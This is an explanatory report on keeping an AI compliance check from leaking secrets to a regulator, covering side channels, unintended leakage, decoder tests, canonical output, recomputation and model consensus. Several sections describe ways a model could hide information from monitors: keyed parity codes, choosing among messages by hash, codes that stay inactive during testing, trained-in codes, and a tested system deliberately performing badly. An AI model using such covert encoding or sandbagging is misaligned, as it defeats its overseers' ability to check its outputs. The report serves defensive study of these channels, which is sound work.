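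The gateway holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. If only the timing were fixed, the owner could still choose how many packets to send in each period. On a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, a 10-millisecond period fits about 625,000 small packets, so the number sent could carry 19 bits per period, or about 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. Cankaya and colleagues therefore fix both the number of packets per connection and the order of the connections.

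Some routes would remain, including faked hardware failures. If the owner can interrupt a response at any of 8,000 tokens, the stopping point carries about 13 bits. Using failure rates that Meta reported while training its Llama 3 model, the researchers estimate that a data centre with 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. An owner who faked failures at that rate could send more than 1,200 bits a day, enough for four 256-bit encryption keys. The inspector could look for unusual failure rates, or the gateway could add fake failures, which would make the system somewhat less reliable.

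The owner could leak much more through the choice of words in the models' answers than through packet timing. Even if the inspector reran the computations to check them, small numerical differences between runs would let the owner hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At full capacity, this comes to 40 million bits a second, enough to export a terabyte of model weights in under three days. Controlling the timing of packets therefore achieves little unless the inspector also restricts their contents. The researchers think a few engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, but the design still needs testing.

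A gateway also cannot stop signals that bypass the network cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers leaks through radio waves, sound, power lines and cooling water. In one experiment it cites, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second by radio through a 15-centimetre concrete wall.

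The survey's proposed defences include metal enclosures, filters on power lines, jamming, sensors and surprise inspections. The jamming relies on a standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies available, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Enclosures weaken the signal and jammers raise the noise. If the signal is less than about 0.7% as strong as the noise, the capacity in bits per second is at most 1% of B in hertz.

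MIRI argues for tolerating a leak of a few thousand bits a second instead of trying to stop every bit. At 5,000 bits a second, exporting a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, and most ways of training a model across several sites would need far more bandwidth. MIRI estimates that equipment built to this tolerance would cost less than 1% of the price of the computers it protects, excluding guards and destructive inspections. The estimate is based on three weeks of research with no prototype.

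The argument is reasonable for model weights, but not for the short secrets in a company's records. At 5,000 bits a second, a 256-bit key would leak in about a twentieth of a second, and 54 megabytes could leak in a day. A company that runs the compliance check on its own premises can set a much stricter limit, because it needs to shield only one machine. It can keep that machine off the network and have someone carry each approved report out by hand.

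## Unintended leakage, deliberate encoding and how to detect them

Once the company has padded its reports, fixed their release time and shielded the machine, the main remaining route for a leak is the answer itself. In deliberate encoding, someone has arranged for the answer to convey a secret, as with the even and odd scores that signal a merger. In unintended leakage, nobody has arranged this, but the answer still depends on the secret. For example, talk of a merger may lead the model to rate the records as slightly riskier. In both cases, a receiver who has learned the pattern can infer something about the secret from the answer.

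Tests can prove more about unintended leakage than about deliberate encoding, because an unintended pattern doesn't adapt. A company that looks for such a pattern carefully has a good chance of finding it, but a deliberate sender can pick a code that the company's tests are unlikely to cover.

### Recovering a protected number from ordinary requests

The most detailed evidence of unintended leakage comes from Fairoze and colleagues, who tested eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They put a random number of one, two, four or eight digits in each model's instructions and told the model never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. They made five direct requests to each model for each of four secrets, and all 160 failed.

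They then made ordinary requests, such as for a list of 20 random two-digit numbers. For each model and secret length, they collected answers for 1,000 secrets, trained decoders (mostly small language models) to predict the secret from the answers, and scored the decoders on cases they had set aside.

| Length of secret | Best result | Result by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | Whole number right 100% of the time (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1% |
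| 4 digits | Whole number right 82% of the time (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits right (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 10% |

These are best-case figures, because the researchers report the request and decoder that worked best for each model. The 82% also depended on adapting the requests. After guessing the first digit, the attacker asked for random numbers starting with that digit, and so on through the number. With fixed requests, the figure for the same model was 44%. Training the adaptive attack took 200,000 queries, which would cost about $5,000 at list prices, but the attacker can reuse the decoder against everyone who uses that model.

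GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast were more resistant. They leaked single digits, but the decoders never beat chance on numbers of four digits or more. In a separate test of deliberate encoding, planted instructions usually got two of the leakier models to hide a protected number in a prearranged feature of their replies.

### How avoiding a secret reveals it

Fairoze and colleagues think the models reveal the number by avoiding it. Suppose a model draws evenly from every value between 00 and 99 except the protected one. After 200 numbers, about 13 other values will also be missing by chance, so the secret is still hard to pick out. After 1,000 numbers, it will almost certainly be the only one missing.

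The researchers call this avoidance suppression, and measure it as

1 − P(secret) / P(chance)

where P(secret) is how often the protected value appears among the numbers of that length in the model's answers, and P(chance) is how often it would appear if all values were equally likely. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the contrast between leaky and resistant models, and it doesn't explain why some leaky models leak more than others. Stronger support comes from a test with several other numbers in the context. The decoders recovered the protected number from most of the leaky models but did no better than chance on its neighbours.

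Stricter instructions sometimes made the leak worse. A decoder trained under the standard instruction correctly decoded 43% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits. It decoded 64% under a long, formal secrecy policy but only 5% under a one-line reminder. The researchers didn't retrain the decoder for each wording, so part of the drop to 5% could reflect a changed pattern rather than a smaller leak. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording.

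Answers still leaked the secret after the researchers deleted every digit from them, so avoided numbers can't be the whole explanation. The test used 178 real user requests and one-digit secrets, which guessing gets right 10% of the time. A decoder that compared the general meaning of the answers recovered Claude Opus 4.6's secret 61% of the time, and one based on response length recovered GPT-5.4's 41% of the time.

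### Secrets in stories, jokes and emails

Models can also leak a secret word through the stories they write. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. One model whose word was "lighthouse" wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A guesser, usually the same model, then read two stories and picked the one whose writer had been given a particular word. Although the word never appeared in the stories, the guesser was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

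Telling the models to avoid anything associated with the word mostly reversed the signal. With GPT-5.4, the guesser was right only 9% of the time, so someone who always chose the other story would have been right 91% of the time. Given the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least ten of its 15 stories in lighthouses, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse".

The leak also grew with model size. In two families of open models, the guesser did little or no better than chance on the smallest models and reached 83–84% on the largest. A company that chooses a more capable model for its better judgement may therefore get more unintended leakage.

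Guessing accuracy for short jokes stayed near chance, at 46–55%, because the models kept telling the same ones. Claude Opus 4.6 told one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words and one about a library for the other four. These jokes are the closest their study came to a narrow output, but the near-chance result does not show that such outputs are safe. If the split were repeatable, a receiver who had learned it could rule out 11 of the 15 words on hearing the library joke, and the choice of joke would carry 0.84 bits. The guesser could not have learned such a pattern because it had no training examples. With only one joke per word, the split could also be an accident.

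Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder for more realistic secrets. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of facts about one fictional user, including health and financial events, and asked for routine texts such as an email to a performance review committee. The decoder then predicted whether a given fact had been in the model's context. Its advantage, meaning the share of present facts it flagged minus the share of absent facts it flagged, was 0.319. A language model that only checked for mentions of the fact scored 0.058.

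In one case, the decoder correctly flagged that the user had read two books on adoption, although the email contained no mention of them. If a fact is present half the time, an advantage of 0.319 corresponds to about 66% accuracy and 0.07 bits. All the facts came from a single profile, so the result may not hold for other people.

### What survives in a verdict or a score

Neither study tested a system that could return only a verdict or a score about the documents it had read. The compliance format would remove most of the traces they found, but not all:

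| Trace of the secret | Can it survive in the compliance report? |
|---|---|
| Themes, imagery and wording | Only through the choice between overlapping reason codes |
| Length and style | No, if the company pads reports and enforces one exact form |
| An avoided number | Yes, if the secret is a number that the score could take |
| A shift in the model's judgement | Yes, in every field |

If the model avoided giving the secret number as its score, a single report would reveal little. Suppose the secret is equally likely to be any whole number from 66 to 76, and the model picks its score uniformly at random from the other ten. The score then rules out one possibility and gives the regulator 0.14 bits. The attacks on protected numbers worked best when each answer contained many numbers, and the regulator can't ask for such answers.

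Shifts in judgement are the more serious concern. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving an earlier score, which was random and always below the pass mark of 4. The note lowered the average grade from seven of the eight models, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The share of texts that these two models passed fell by 22 and 14 percentage points respectively.

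If grades followed a normal distribution, a receiver could tell from one GPT-4.1 grade whether the note was there about 63% of the time. The receiver would learn much less about the earlier score in the note, because changing that score had little effect on the probabilities behind GPT-4.1's grades, while adding a note had a large one. An old internal audit score in the company's records could plausibly affect the compliance check in the same way. A merger plan might not, since it looks irrelevant to compliance, whereas an earlier grade looks relevant to grading.

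Borderline cases are probably the most exposed to unintended leakage. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman in which confident models resisted irrelevant numbers and unsure models remained open to their influence, whether or not their answers were right. The records that allow the largest number of acceptable answers may therefore also be the ones where stray details affect the answer most.

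For yes/no verdicts, the best evidence is *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, changing one attribute of an application at a time. Attributes that the models rarely gave as a reason typically shifted approval rates by 3 to 5 percentage points. For instance, adding one sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 points.

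If about half of applications succeed, a single verdict with a 3.7-point shift carries only roughly a thousandth of a bit about the applicant's religion. A receiver would need about 2,000 independent verdicts on similar applications to be 95% sure. This is reassuring for one company's records, but the study looked for unexplained bias, not the largest possible leak.

### Training a decoder to look for leaks

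A company can test for leakage by acting as the receiver. It writes invented records in pairs that differ only in whether they mention a merger, runs the system on all of them, and trains a decoder on some of the resulting reports. It then measures the decoder's advantage on the rest. If half the records mention a merger, the advantage is 2 × accuracy − 1, so 60% accuracy gives an advantage of 0.2.

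The company also needs a control, because a decoder can appear to work by chance. Fairoze and colleagues retrained each decoder on the same answers with the secrets shuffled, which left no real relationship between them to learn. Each decoder's advantage fell to 0.02 or less.

A narrow output makes this test easier. For one score and one yes/no secret, the best decoder is a 101-row table showing which group of records produced each score more often. The company needs enough test runs to fill in the table, but it doesn't need a sophisticated classifier. Patterns spread over several reports are harder to find, because a sequence of ten scores has about 10²⁰ possible values.

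A positive result shows that the output depends on the merger, but not why. Part of the measured advantage may be overt disclosure, because the merger might actually raise the risk of non-compliance. Even if it doesn't, the test can't distinguish deliberate encoding by the supplier from an unintended shift in the output.

### How many scores a test needs

Suppose the company suspects that the parity of the score matches the merger code 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there is no code. It wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real code. The standard formula for the number of scores is

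n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. The result is about 194 scores, each from a separate invented company. Weaker codes need far more:

| Parity matches the secret | Scores needed |
|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 29 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 51% | 19,620 |

A receiver can read a code from far fewer reports than a tester needs to detect it. The receiver already knows the code and only has to decide whether parity matches "merger" 60% or 40% of the time, a gap twice as wide as the tester's. That is why about 70 independent scores were enough for a receiver to reach 95% accuracy in the earlier calculation.

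A leak is still possible when parity matches the code exactly half the time. If it matches in 97 of 194 scores, the 95% confidence interval for the match rate runs from 43% to 57%.

Testing more secrets again raises the number of scores needed, because with enough tests one secret will look significant by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 candidate secrets, each needs about 464 scores instead of 194.

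Arcuschin and colleagues used this correction in a method for finding influences that nobody had listed in advance. A language model read 30 sample applications and proposed attributes that might matter. Software then created versions with and without each attribute, and the researchers counted the pairs in which the decision changed. If an attribute has no consistent effect, changes from "no" to "yes" should be about as common as the reverse. They tested this with McNemar's test. They used 766 to 2,500 applications for each attribute and found effects that earlier manual studies had missed, such as a preference for applicants who spoke Spanish.

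### Comparing an informed receiver with an uninformed checker

A trained decoder shows how much an output reveals. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose a measure of how well the information is hidden. They compare a receiver who knows the code with a checker of similar ability who doesn't, and give both the same task, such as guessing whether the company plans a merger. The steganographic gap is

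gap = (receiver's gain from seeing the output) − (checker's gain from seeing it)

Suppose both start at 50% accuracy. With the score, the receiver reaches 90% and the checker 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so the checker misses three-quarters of what the receiver can use.

In one experiment, researchers trained versions of a small model to keep track of coin flips. One wrote its working in plain words, while another used code words such as "Sun" and "East" for heads. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the plain version tried to use the coded working, and close to zero when the coded version read its own working.

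They also trained a model to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries through a single feature, such as writing "employment" for one nationality and "job" for the other. The correct loan decision depended on nationality. A receiver trained on the code always decided correctly, while a checker without the code was right 48% to 74% of the time, depending on the feature.

A message can leak information even when the gap is zero. In another loan experiment, the model described favoured applicants more positively, and both the receiver and the checker predicted the decision with 88% accuracy. The message isn't steganographic by this definition, because any capable reader can pick up the tone. In Holtzman and West's study, other models were sometimes better at matching stories to their secret words than the model that wrote them. Claude Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek V3.2's stories correctly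 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself. A company worried about its secrets should therefore measure the receiver's total gain, and use the gap to judge how much its own checkers would miss.

A positive gap doesn't prove intent either, because the checker may be less capable than the receiver. Anwar and colleagues give an example with no hidden message. The receiver sees a noisy number and guesses correctly 69% of the time, while the checker can't interpret the number and stays at 50%. They suggest repeating the comparison with stronger checkers. If the gap persists, deliberate hiding becomes more likely.

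The measure is hard to apply to a real audit, because a dishonest regulator won't show the company how well it can decode messages. The company would have to train a substitute receiver, which brings back the problem of finding the code. If the receiver is an AI system that the company can test, it might deliberately perform badly.

### Why a failed test proves little

A decoder may miss a leak because it uses the wrong feature of the answers. In the test with digits removed, a decoder based on meaning recovered Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret 12.5% of the time, barely above chance, while one based on response length recovered it 57.5% of the time from the same answers. *F-BLEAU* (2019), a paper on estimating leakage from a system's inputs and outputs, notes that no estimator can learn fastest in every case. The near-chance result for doll purchases in the πCreds experiment likewise doesn't rule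 out leakage.

The company may also be testing for the wrong secret. If the score's parity reveals whether a lawsuit is pending, tests about mergers will find nothing unless the two are related. Anwar and colleagues show that results can depend sharply on the question. They scrambled the letters in written solutions to mathematics problems but left the numbers unchanged. The gap was almost zero when the task was to find the answer, but large when it was to spot remarks about being tested.

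A test can check for the right secret and still miss the leak if the sender and receiver share a key. Suppose the key is a list of random bits, one for each report. When the bit is 0, an even score means a merger, and when it is 1, an odd score does. The receiver can read every message correctly. Without the key, an even score is equally likely whether or not there is a merger, so collecting more scores doesn't help detect the leak.

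Comparing the scores with those of an honest model may not help either. If an honest model would choose between 70 and 71 at random, the sender can use the coded bit to choose instead, and both scores will appear exactly as often as they would from the honest model. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* cites practical schemes that do this for ordinary text.

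Paired records can sometimes expose a keyed code. If the company restores the system to exactly the same state, keeps the report number and date the same, and changes only the merger, the key bit stays the same and the parity flips. McNemar's test would miss this, because the flips go in each direction equally often. The company should instead count how often the score changes in either direction and compare that with repeated runs on identical records. This works only if the system can repeat a run exactly and the company knows which fact to change.

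Anwar and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of tasks, a sender can construct a message that produces no gap on any of them and still tells the receiver something else, so no fixed list of tests can catch every hidden message. However, a message that escapes a test must be useless for that task, so the sender has to leave out every secret that the list tests for. This assumes that the tester can measure what the real receiver, who has the key, would learn.

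A code can also stay inactive during testing. The model might use it only when the records mention a particular supplier, or when they don't look like invented test data. If one set of records in a thousand would activate the code, there is an 82% chance that none of 194 randomly chosen sets would activate it.

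## Canonical output: one permitted form for each answer

If the company can't rely on tests to find a hidden code, it can remove the choices that a code needs. Some of those choices affect only how the model writes an answer, such as whether the score comes before the verdict. Canonicalization removes these by converting every answer to its canonical form, the single permitted way of writing it, and it withholds nothing from the regulator.

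### Counting the bits in the formatting

Suppose the agreement requires only that the report be in JSON, a common text format that lists named fields, and that it contain a verdict, a score and a reason code. The model can then write the same answer in thousands of ways:

| What the model can vary | Options | Bits | Rule that removes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the three fields | 6 | 2.58 | Verdict, then score, then code |
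| Spelling ("non-compliant", "Non-compliant", "NON-COMPLIANT", "noncompliant") | 4 | 2 | One exact spelling |
| Precision of the score (71, 71.0, 71.00, 71.000) | 4 | 2 | Whole numbers only |
| An empty "comments" field at the end | 2 | 1 | No optional fields |
| A space after each of the five colons and commas | 32 | 5 | No spaces |
| All of these together | 6,144 | 12.58 | |

The formatting can therefore carry slightly more than the answer, which is limited to 12.24 bits. The table is also a low estimate, because JSON allows any number of spaces and a 100-character comments field could hold more than 650 bits.

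Some variations are invisible on a screen, because several different characters look like a hyphen and others have no width. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a filter for text leaving an AI agent that canonicalizes the text first and runs most later checks only on the cleaned-up version, though its detectors still examine the original. The company should likewise keep the model's raw output in its own log, because odd formatting that appears mainly when the records mention a merger would be good evidence of a code.

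The safest design passes on none of the model's text. A short program reads the three values, looks each one up in a list of permitted values, and writes the report itself. If a value is missing, appears twice or isn't on the list, the program discards the output and issues the standard "undetermined" report at the usual time. Rewriting the report is safer than inspecting the model's version, because two programs can read the same irregular text differently. If a report contained two scores, the company's checker might read the first and the regulator's software the second.

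This program should run after every other step that edits the report. Tailor treats any change to a message after the final check, even translation or redaction, as a serious design defect unless the system checks the message again.

### Freedom of form and freedom of answer

In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a hidden message survives canonicalization. A small language model read invented incident records and wrote short messages giving the type of fault, its severity and a summary. A fixed program used the fault type and severity to assign each incident to one of 16 routes. Each record also contained a private bit that was irrelevant to the route.

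The dishonest sender generated up to 16 ordinary messages for each record. It computed a hash of each message, a digest that changes unpredictably with the text, and sent the first one whose hash ended in the private bit. A receiver who knew the method recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. Routing accuracy hardly changed, at 98.6% compared with 98.9% for an honest sender. Monitors that checked for unusual structure, wording or improbable text did no better than chance.

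The researchers then replaced every message with one of 17 fixed strings, one for each route and one for unreadable messages. The program still made the same decision every time, but the receiver now recovered the private bit 49.95% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

Pandey and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any sender. If the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route, the canonical message can reveal at most 2ε bits about it, where ε is the fraction of incidents sent to the wrong route. At a 1.4% error rate, the limit is 0.028 bits. It holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. A sender can therefore leak more only by making more mistakes, which the company can count.

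A looser formula covers everything in the record that doesn't affect the right answer. With K possible outputs, the leak is at most

h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)

where h is the binary entropy. If every field of the compliance report had one right value and 5% of reports contained an error, this would allow about 0.9 bits per report, compared with 12.24 for the format alone.

These limits are so low because each incident has one right route. Canonicalization gives the model only one way to write each score, but if any score from 66 to 76 is fair, the model can still leak up to 3.46 bits through its choice among those 11 scores.

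The boundary between the two can depend on a decision about meaning. In one of Tailor's examples, the canonical form changes the action "notify" to "report", which is harmless only if the two words mean the same thing to the recipient. The company and the regulator could merge the overlapping reason codes "Records incomplete" and "Invoices missing". This would remove a choice that could carry one bit, but the regulator would no longer learn which one applied.

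### Breaking ties by a public rule

A tie-breaking rule removes the system's freedom to choose among acceptable answers by specifying which one it must give. For example, the agreement could require the midpoint of the range of fair scores (71 for a range of 66 to 76) and the lowest-numbered reason code that fits.

Some fixed rules would consistently favour one side, as "always give the lowest fair score" would favour companies. In those cases, public randomness can select the score instead. The assessor first commits to the list of fair scores. A public source then publishes a random number, and the remainder after dividing it by the length of the list selects the score. If the fair scores are the 11 whole numbers from 66 to 76 and the random number is 1,000, the remainder is 10, which selects 76 when counting from zero. The assessor has to commit first because, if it already knew the number,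 it could adjust the list to get a particular score. Tailor's protocol also ties the number to the messages already sent, so that a sender can't keep drawing until it gets a convenient one.

Both methods require someone other than the sender to list the acceptable answers, because a model that draws up the list can hide its message there. For example, a range of 66 to 76 produces a middle score of 71, while 67 to 77 produces 72. But a person who could list the fair scores for any set of records would already have done most of the assessment. Lampson's masking has the same problem with verdicts.

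Tie-breaking is easier for individual tokens than for risk scores. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests that when rounding differences leave several tokens almost tied, the server could pick one by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Ordinary software can find these near-ties from the model's own probabilities, but no similar calculation gives the range of fair risk scores.

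The company can reduce the problem by asking narrower questions. The model might answer twenty factual questions, such as whether the company reported each accident within seven days, and a published formula could turn the answers into a score, which would leave no choice of score once the answers are fixed. If one answer is doubtful, two scores are possible and the sender can use one bit instead of 3.46 bits.

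### A protocol that rejects unproven messages

Tailor combines canonical forms, public randomness and proofs in a protocol for AI agents that exchange messages. A small checking program admits a message only if it passes six checks:

- It refers to the current version of the rules.
- It uses the public random number assigned to that turn.
- It includes a correct digest of the messages admitted so far.
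- Its content fits a restricted set of fields and values.
- Its names, numbers and ordering are in canonical form.
- A proof or a hardware attestation ties all these parts together.

If a message fails any check, the program rejects it and gives a reason. In the compliance check, that reason would go into the company's own log, like other error details.

The protocol comes with an upper limit on leakage. Let S be the secret, Zₜ the restricted content of message t, and Rₜ an allowance for channels that the checks don't fully close, such as timing and the use of tools. Given the permitted information and the public random numbers, the leakage over the whole exchange is at most

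Σ I(S; Zₜ | earlier messages and permitted information) + Σ Rₜ

The limit is accurate only if the allowances are. If the company declared no leakage through timing but the report could arrive in any of 60 distinguishable slots, the total could be too low by 5.9 bits. The first term also includes any message hidden in the choice between 70 and 71, so the protocol needs a tie-breaking rule as much as a simpler system does.

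The evidence comes from a single-author preprint. In tests with deterministic controls, a decoder gained no advantage over guessing (0.0000), and the estimated leakage was 0.0636 bits. Tests with small open models (7 and 8 billion parameters) covered six kinds of task, including planning and negotiation, where the results mentioned earlier were much less reassuring. Tailor also ran an automated search for better codes. The best one gave a decoder an advantage of only 0.05, but the same results include a worst-case leakage estimate of 2.585 bits, which is hard to reconcile with so small an advantage. The tests included no commercial models, and the search adjusted predefined encodings instead of training a language model to hide information.

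It is also unclear how much the proofs add. In a comparison of simpler defences, a fixed format alone reduced the decoder's average advantage from 0.315 to 0.000, so proofs could not have measurably improved the result. Tailor argues that proofs give stronger assurance against senders that adapt.

The median delay was 27.53 seconds when the system proved every message. When it proved only about one in six, the others took 0.327 milliseconds. The longer delay would be a nuisance in a conversation between agents but wouldn't matter for a daily compliance report.

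### Running the model a second time

A different defence is recomputation, in which a second party runs the same model on the same input and rejects the answer if the results differ. The regulator can't do this without seeing the records, so the company or a third party that both sides trust would have to do it.

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, but software generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the model, the input and the seed can work out which token the model should have produced. This check would expose the sender in Pandey and colleagues' experiment, since only one of its 16 candidates could match the agreed seed. The company and the regulator should fix the seed before anyone loads the records. Otherwise the sender could try different seeds until the report carried its message, as a dishonest signer tries nonces.

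In practice, honest reruns often differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips perform many additions, in an order that can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

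Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always took the most likely token. In their own tests with a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched between the original run and the check. Where the tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

Even this small variation makes it impractical to reject every difference in long texts. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, compared honest runs of four models with reruns. Between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens differed, and 41% to 87% of complete responses contained at least one difference. If differences occurred independently at those rates, a strict checker would reject only 4% to 16% of honest ten-token reports.

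If a checker tolerates small differences in output, a sender can hide information by imitating those differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* estimates that its checks would reduce the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the amount possible without them. Stealing a terabyte of model weights would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

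The same tolerance protects a short secret much less. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a monitor that accumulates evidence over many responses while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. It caught attackers who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 responses. Attackers who knew the seed could confine their changes to near-ties. On one model, they sent 0.03 bits per token and escaped detection for all 250 responses in the test. At that rate, a single 300-token answer carries about nine bits, almost enough to identify one company from a list of 600.

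In the compliance check, most of those tokens could be in private working that the regulator never sees. A tampered server might still use near-ties in the working to steer the model to a particular final score, so the second run has to cover the working as well as the report.

### Making the two runs match exactly

Tolerating differences may be unnecessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that standard software on Nvidia chips gave identical results on repeated runs, with no special settings, as long as five things stayed the same:

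- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the work was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together at each step

The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Using different software for that step fixed this in one of them.

The second party doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the chips' rounding. It exactly reproduced the results of one main component of a small model for four kinds of Nvidia chip. For the more complicated attention component, it matched all 71 million intermediate values in a test with 4,000 tokens. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include most leading models. However, repeated runs of several such models on real chips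 matched each other.

Another approach is to rewrite the software so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affects the output. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one such system produced 1,000 identical outputs but ran about 61.5% slower, and that later work cut the slowdown to about 34%. Some individual operations slow down far more. *CoRun* (2026) measured slowdowns of up to 36 times for matrix multiplication. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that gives identical results across three generations of Nvidia chips for a model's linear layers, which do much of its arithmetic.

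These costs matter to a company with millions of users, but the compliance check handles only one set of records a day. It can therefore process one request at a time on a fixed type of machine, using software that avoids the order-dependent additions. It can then reject any report that differs from its recomputed version. It should recompute every report, because spot checks are weak protection for short secrets.

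Cryptographic proofs could replace the second run, but they are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token to prove that a model with 7 billion parameters ran correctly. At that rate, a ten-token report would take more than seven hours, not counting any private working. Tailor's proofs take less than half a minute, so they presumably cover how the system built the message from its declared content, not the language model's computation.

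### When the model itself contains the code

A more basic weakness of recomputation is that it can't detect a leak trained into the model. Suppose the supplier trained the model to give an odd score when the records mention a merger. This behaviour is part of the model's weights, so a second run gives the same score and the checker releases the report. An exact match shows only that the agreed model produced the answer. Cryptographic proofs of the computation have the same limitation.

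*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explicitly excludes leaks that are part of the model's intended behaviour. This exclusion matters in practice because Meier and colleagues trained models to hide 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text with 87% accuracy.

The objection also applies when nobody tampered with the model. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to prefer reason code 3, the model reads that instruction in the second run too and is likely to follow it again. If talk of a merger unintentionally raises the model's risk score by a point, it does so in both runs. Recomputation protects the company against a tampered server, a manipulated seed or a sender that picks among several outputs, but not against a dishonest supplier of the model itself.

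Exact repetition has one use against a dishonest model. It lets the company run the paired-record test for codes that depend on a secret key, although the company still has to think of the right fact to change.

### Requiring independent models to agree

One reply to the deterministic-leak objection is to use models from different suppliers and release only what they agree on. Suppose three models assess the records separately, and any disagreement about the verdict produces "undetermined". If two of them are honest and agree, a dishonest third can only match their verdict or force an "undetermined", which limits its leak to one bit.

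Requiring exact agreement is too strict for scores, since honest models often differ by a few points. Taking the median of three scores works better. If the two honest models give 68 and 73, the dishonest one can set the result to any of the six scores from 68 to 73, which lets it leak up to 2.58 bits. If both honest models give 70, the result is 70 whatever score the third gives. The defence is therefore weakest in borderline cases, where honest models are most likely to disagree.

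*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) tests a related algorithm that compares several models and declines to answer when they don't agree enough. In a small experiment with images, the algorithm never returned one containing a hidden message, though this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. Under the strictest setting, it declined to answer 37% of the time.

Models from different companies are less independent than they appear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses shared components as another possible cause.

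Extra copies of the same model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.78, three models from different companies count as about 1.2.

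This is a serious problem for unintended leakage. If all three models rate companies with merger plans as slightly riskier, they will agree on the higher score and the regulator will learn something about the merger. An instruction hidden in the records could also influence all three models at once. The problem is smaller for deliberate codes, because two models can make the same forecasting mistakes without sharing a supplier's secret code. A dishonest supplier would have to recruit a second supplier, or tamper with training data that both use, to control the agreed answer.

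Requiring the models to agree is therefore a good defence against one dishonest supplier, although that supplier can still send a signal by forcing an "undetermined". The company can at least log each model's answer privately and replace a model that disagrees with the others unusually often.

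## Paraphrasing, rounding and noise

A canonical form works for a score or a reason code, but nobody can list in advance every sentence that a written justification might need. If the regulator requires a justification, the company can paraphrase the model's text before releasing it. It can also round scores, or add random errors to scores and verdicts. These methods don't depend on the model's cooperation, but each can make an honest answer less accurate or less precise.

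### Rewriting a justification with a second model

A paraphraser is a second language model that rewords text while keeping its meaning. Suppose the compliance model explains its score with "The firm filed three accident reports late", using "firm" rather than "company" to signal a merger. The paraphraser might turn this into "Three accident reports arrived after the deadline". The new wording removes the signal but still tells the regulator why the score is high.

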